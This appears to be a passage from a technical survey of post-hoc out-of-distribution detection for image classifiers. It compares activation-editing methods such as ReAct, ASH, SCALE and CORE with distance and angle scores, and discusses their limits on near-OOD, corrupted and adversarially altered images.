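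1. Pick M of the training classes at random, and train a new network on the remaining classes. Repeat this with different random choices to get N networks.
2. For each network, draw S samples of images from the classes it knows and S samples from the classes it has never seen. The second kind plays the part of the OOD data.
3. Search for the setting that gives the lowest loss, averaged over all N networks and S samples. The loss can be the FPR95 or the negative of the AUROC.
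4. Do this for several values of M, draw new samples, and keep the value of M whose best setting does best on them.
5. Use the chosen setting on the original network, which knows all the classes.

Averaging over many networks keeps the result from depending on a single choice of omitted classes. If the number of omitted classes, M, is small, the simulated OOD data covers very few of the inputs the detector might receive, but if M is large, the new networks differ too much from the one that will be deployed.

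The omitted classes come from the same dataset as the known ones, so they resemble near-OOD data. Mondal and colleagues expect a detector tuned on these hard examples to also detect easier, more distant ones. Their results for ReAct on CIFAR-100 only partly support this, because tuning on noise worked better for textures.

Step 4 compares losses from different tests, because each value of M comes with its own networks and its own simulated OOD images. The value of M with the lowest loss may be the one that makes the easiest test, and it needn't give the best setting for the original network. (The paper's formulas for steps 3 and 4 pick the highest value instead of the lowest, probably by mistake, since the text describes minimising the loss.) Mondal and colleagues choose the noise level for their noise baseline in the same way, and the problem is clearer there. Very strong noise is easy to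 tell apart from photographs at almost any ceiling, so a low loss is weak evidence that the ceiling suits real images.

Mondal and colleagues report that their method consistently beats using noise or adversarial images for detectors with many parameters, but that all the methods perform comparably for detectors with few. ReAct, ASH and SCALE each have only one parameter, a percentile, so they belong to the group that gets no consistent benefit from the extra training. That training also takes a lot of compute because it involves many extra networks.

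Another option is to choose a detector based on measurements of the trained network, instead of tuning one detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried this with eight measurements of neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network to cluster each class's activations around their average and align those averages with the last layer's weights. They used the VGG-13 networks to learn which of 22 scores tend to do well at each degree of collapse. They then predicted a shortlist of about eight scores for each ResNet-18 from its measurements, without any OOD data.

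The best score on the shortlist came much closer in AUGRC to the best of all 22 than any single fixed score did, with a gap 55% to 80% smaller depending on how distant the OOD sets were. This comparison overstates the method's benefit, because it uses the best of the eight shortlisted scores, and a user still has to pick one. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, the gap was 36% smaller for near and middle OOD sets and 65% smaller for far ones. On 47 ImageNet networks, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones. None of the 22 candidates was an activation edit, so nobody has yet shown that such measurements can predict when ReAct or SCALE will make detection worse.

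## What no edit of the activations can recover

A detector that edits the penultimate activations and then takes the energy score uses the activation vector **a**, the last layer's weights W and constants b, and sometimes stored numbers such as a ceiling or a reference profile. Only **a** changes from image to image. If a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce the same **a**, they get the same edited activations f(**a**), the same logits and the same score. This is true for any edit and any score that depend on the image only through **a**.

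The practical problem is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images in activation space, since two photographs almost never produce exactly the same 2,048 activations. If a region holds one unfamiliar image for every two familiar ones, thoroughly mixed, a detector must either accept the unfamiliar images or reject the familiar ones with them. The best possible ranking orders images by p_ID(**a**)/p_OOD(**a**), the ratio of the familiar to the unfamiliar probability density at the activation vector **a**. Its AUROC is an upper limit for every score computed from **a**, with or without an edit.

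### What an edit can recover

The energy score falls short of that limit because it depends on **a** only through the logits. An edit can do better because it changes the activations before the last layer adds them up. For example, ASH-B separated **u** from an input with the same logits.

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate activations and only 1,000 ImageNet logits, so **a** can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit. Clipping and pruning make some of these movements affect the logits, so they can recover information that the last layer would have discarded, but not information that earlier layers have already lost. A ViT-B/16 has 768 penultimate activations for the same 1,000 classes, so its logits probably determine **a** completely, and the loss comes from reducing the 1,000 logits to one number.

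Some methods avoid the same-vector argument by using information besides **a**. AdaSCALE compares **a** with the activations of a slightly changed copy of the image, and two images with the same **a** may have different activations after the change. Catalyst and DAVIS use the feature maps before averaging, which can differ even when their averages are the same. But two images that match on every measurement a method uses still get the same score, and none of these methods can detect a difference that the network's layers don't respond to.

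Extra information also doesn't guarantee better detection. Kim and colleagues found that, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, AdaSCALE-A had a lower AUROC than the energy score on both CIFAR-100 images (81.99% versus 85.00%) and TinyImageNet (83.65% versus 86.44%).

### Why familiar and unfamiliar activations overlap

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that unfamiliar inputs overlap with known classes because of how classifiers learn. Training a network to tell cars from trucks rewards features that separate those two classes, not features that would set a dog apart from both, so a dog may end up among the trucks. A distance score measures how unusual the activations are and a logit score measures how uncertain the label is, but neither measures whether the image comes from another distribution. A network can give an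 uncertain label to an ambiguous photograph of a known class and a confident label to an unfamiliar object. Li and colleagues conclude that better scores, larger models and training on outliers can't remove this mismatch.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The distance-based Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

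Li and colleagues also tried to measure the overlap in two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each OOD set, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD activations and tested it on new images. Even with OOD examples to train on, the classifier could not clearly separate the harder sets from ID data. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is too strong, because a curved boundary can separate activations that a linear classifier can't. The irreducible error may therefore be lower than their estimate.

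Another part of the error can be reduced only by using knowledge of the OOD data. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD activations and kept between 32 and 256 of them, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC. This improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 points on average. But on a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with one OOD set made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. VRA and OptFS had a similar problem because the best curve for editing activations also depends on the OOD images.

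These experiments use the Mahalanobis detector instead of an activation edit, but ReAct, ASH and SCALE start from the same vectors. The critique is most convincing for near-OOD images, and must be reconciled with far-OOD results such as ASH-S's AUROC of over 97% on iNaturalist and Textures. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis may explain these results, since an unfamiliar object can stand out merely because it lacks features the network has learned. A dog has most of the features that a network uses to recognise cats, so this signal fails in Li and colleagues' example. Their argument shows that a classifier's activations are not guaranteed to reveal new classes, although they may still reveal many of them.

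### Distances in the same activations

Distance and angle scores have the same limit when they use only **a**. If one of them outperforms an edited energy score, **a** contains useful information that the edited score does not use.

Kim and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector and CADRef usually beat Anti-coherence on networks with negative activations. They also tested KNN and NNGuide, which multiplies the energy score by the input's similarity to nearby training images. The table gives average AUROCs over the five OpenOOD sets for six of the ten ImageNet networks.

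| Network | Anti-coherence | Mahalanobis | KNN | NNGuide | CADRef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.65% | 66.58% | 81.69% | 86.50% | 89.43% |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.27% | 51.56% | 76.18% | 82.91% | 86.60% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.92% | 86.77% | 84.01% | 84.56% | 86.24% |
| Swin-B | 83.29% | 86.74% | 85.67% | 86.74% | 87.24% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 86.32% | 87.30% | 86.61% | 86.92% | 88.07% |
| DeiT3-B | 83.44% | 86.76% | 83.69% | 82.09% | 87.28% |

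The best competing method in the full comparison outperforms Anti-coherence by 1.7 to 4.0 points on the seven networks with negative activations, but does about a point worse on the three with a ReLU. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say that activation shaping works best on networks such as ResNet.

An edit can also come before a distance. The Mahalanobis detector computes

(**a** − **m**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**a** − **m**)

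for each class and takes the smallest result, where **m** is the class's average activation vector and Σ describes how activations vary together within classes. Guglielmo and Masana applied Ranked Activation Shift first, so all vectors have the same length and the distance depends only on the order of the units.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the edit lowered the Mahalanobis detector's average FPR95 from 79.5% to 50.0%. Rescaling the vectors to equal length lowered it only to 72.9%, so length explains little of the gain there, unlike on ConvNeXt-B and Swin. On CIFAR-10, the edit lowered FPR95 from 69.5% to 41.0%, while rescaling lowered it to 46.2%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the edit barely changed FPR95, from 49.5% to 48.9%.

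Guglielmo and Masana repeated the test with the relative Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how typical an image is of the training data as a whole. Ranked Activation Shift improved both distances on all five networks. So discarding the activations' sizes can help a distance score as well as an energy score. Since this only removes information, the original distances must have given those sizes too much weight.

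### Relative angles

Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, propose a score called ORA, which measures an angle instead of a distance:

1. For the predicted class and one other class, find the boundary where their logits are equal, and the point on it closest to **a**.
2. Measure the angle between **a** and that point, as seen from the average activation vector of all ID images.
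3. Repeat this for every other class, and use the largest angle as the score.

A larger angle means a more familiar image. The largest angle usually belongs to a class to which the network assigns a very low probability. Scoring images by the smallest angle instead, which belongs to a close competitor, raised FPR95 on ImageNet from 25.04% to 79.15%.

Activation edits improved ORA too. The following results are averages over the four OOD sets of the older ImageNet suite:

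| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ORA | 25.04% | 94.26% |
| ORA with ASH | 23.47% | 94.58% |
| ORA with SCALE | 23.34% | 94.37% |
| ORA with ReAct | 20.36% | 96.29% |

These figures come from a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, which draws together the activations of images from the same class and pushes different classes apart. Unedited energy scores fail on this network, with an FPR95 of 98.46%. On an ordinary ResNet-50, ORA alone has an FPR95 of 43.63%, compared with 31.43% for ReAct with the energy score, as reported in its own paper, and 22.80% for ASH-S. The comparison is reasonable because Demirel and colleagues use the same four sets and report the same 58.41% for the unedited energy score. Using angles therefore doesn't make activation editing unnecessary on the networks researchers designed it for.

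ORA does better on a wider range of networks. Its average FPR95 over nine ImageNet networks is 38.34%, compared with 62.18% for the energy score and 41.52% for the next-best method. In Demirel and colleagues' table, ORA is best on four of the nine networks and fifth on two others, although they state that it is best on five and among the top three on all of them.

### CORE

CORE, the method of Yang and colleagues, splits **a** into two perpendicular parts. If **w** is the predicted class's row of weights, the first part is

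(**a** · **w** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**

and the residual is whatever remains. The predicted class's logit depends only on the first part. For each class, CORE averages the residuals of some training images and stores the direction of the average. At test time it computes the cosine of the angle between the image's residual and the stored direction for the predicted class. It puts this cosine and the ordinary energy score on a common scale and adds them.

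In the six-unit example, class A has weights (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The residual of **u** is (0.33, 0.33, −0.67, 1, 1, 0), and the residual of the unfamiliar input **v** = (7, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) is (3.67, −1.33, −2.33, 0, 0, 0). If **u** is the only training image, the cosine similarity to its residual is 1 for **u** and 0.31 for **v**. The lower cosine correctly identifies **v** as the less familiar input, although **v** has the higher logit.

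The table gives average AUROCs over eight OOD sets in each setting.

| Network and ID data | Energy score | ReAct | SCALE | Mahalanobis, equal lengths | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 80.4% | 81.4% | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
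| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% |

SCALE matches CORE on ResNet-50, so rescaling gains as much there without the residual. CORE clearly outperforms both edits on the transformers. The cosine alone beats the energy score on all three ImageNet networks, with 88.2% on Swin-B, but does worse on CIFAR-100. About 13 training images per class were enough for the ImageNet results.

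The residual, which Yang and colleagues describe as everything the classifier discards, is perpendicular only to the predicted class's weights, so other logits can depend on it. In the example, the residual of **u** contains the two units that give class B its logit of 2. The measured correlations between the two signals are moderate, at 0.30 and 0.40 in two settings. Yang and colleagues argue that the signals fail almost independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the vector, but perpendicular parts can still vary together.

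CORE is weakest on near-OOD images. With the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 images is 77.4%, compared with 79.2% for the energy score alone. Yang and colleagues attribute this to residuals that point in the same direction as those of ID images, and consider the weakness inherent in any method that tests for class membership. When an unfamiliar image matches an image of a known class in both logit and residual, the two images have the same activation vector, and no edit of the activations can separate them.

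### Corrupted and restyled images of known classes

A blurred photograph of a dog, or a cartoon of one, comes from a different distribution than ordinary dog photographs but still shows a known class. OpenOOD's full-spectrum tests count such images as ID, along with the ordinary test images, so a detector should accept both and still reject images of new classes.

Guglielmo and Masana report full-spectrum results for several edits. Average AUROCs over the five OOD sets are as follows, next to the results without altered images:

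| Method | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, full-spectrum | ImageNet-200, ordinary | ImageNet-200, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 84.03% | 66.67% | 87.51% | 58.96% |
| ReAct | 87.15% | 73.64% | 88.13% | 60.86% |
| DICE | 83.80% | 71.43% | 87.19% | 60.64% |
| ASH-S | 89.68% | 76.25% | 90.51% | 67.18% |
| Ranked Activation Shift | 86.55% | 70.25% | 89.51% | 63.61% |

Every method loses at least 12 points on ImageNet and 23 on ImageNet-200. The edits lose less than the energy score, and ASH-S remains the best of the five. DICE, which gives no improvement on ordinary images, beats the energy score by almost 5 points on the full-spectrum ImageNet test. But GradNorm, which uses gradients and doesn't edit activations, reaches 75.17% on the same test, close to ASH-S.

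Results on near-OOD images are much worse than the averages. On SSB-Hard with ImageNet-200 as the ID data, the energy score has an AUROC of 47.56%, ReAct 47.25%, Ranked Activation Shift 47.42% and ASH-S 50.96%, where chance is 50%. A full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for ordinary and altered ID images. The ordinary images raise the average, so the AUROC for altered images alone must be even lower. The first three detectors therefore score an altered image of a known class below an image of a new but similar class more than half the time.

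The familiarity hypothesis may explain this. Blur removes some of the features that the network uses to recognise a dog, and a new animal also lacks some of them. Both images therefore have weaker activations, and the edit has no label to distinguish one cause from the other. Rejecting the blurred dog is correct if the detector is meant to flag any change of distribution, but it is an error if the detector is meant to keep every image that the network can still classify.

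### Deliberately altered images

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, often in ways people can't see, to make a classifier mislabel it. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 16 post-hoc detectors, including ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE, flag such images as unusual.

Lorenz and colleagues rate only two of the 16 detectors as even partly robust, the Mahalanobis detector and its relative version, and neither is one of the four edits. One likely reason is that changes which push an image towards a wrong label also tend to raise that label's logit, and an image with a high logit counts as familiar under the energy score. The Mahalanobis detectors use distance from the class averages, which may still be large when the logit is high.

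The alterations in this study target the classifier, not the detector, so the four edits fail a comparatively easy test. The results don't measure how well the edits would detect images altered specifically to evade them. Lorenz and colleagues put defence against such adaptive attacks at the last level of their proposed roadmap for testing detectors. The worst case at that level is an altered image with the same penultimate activations as an ordinary ID image. By the same-vector argument, every edit of those activations accepts both images or rejects both.

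The feature maps may still contain a trace of the alteration. Lorenz and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial changes consistently shifted which regions of an image contribute most to a network's decision, and they developed a measure of that shift. Their measure uses the positions of activations within the maps. Averaging removes those positions before ReAct, ASH or SCALE edits the activations.
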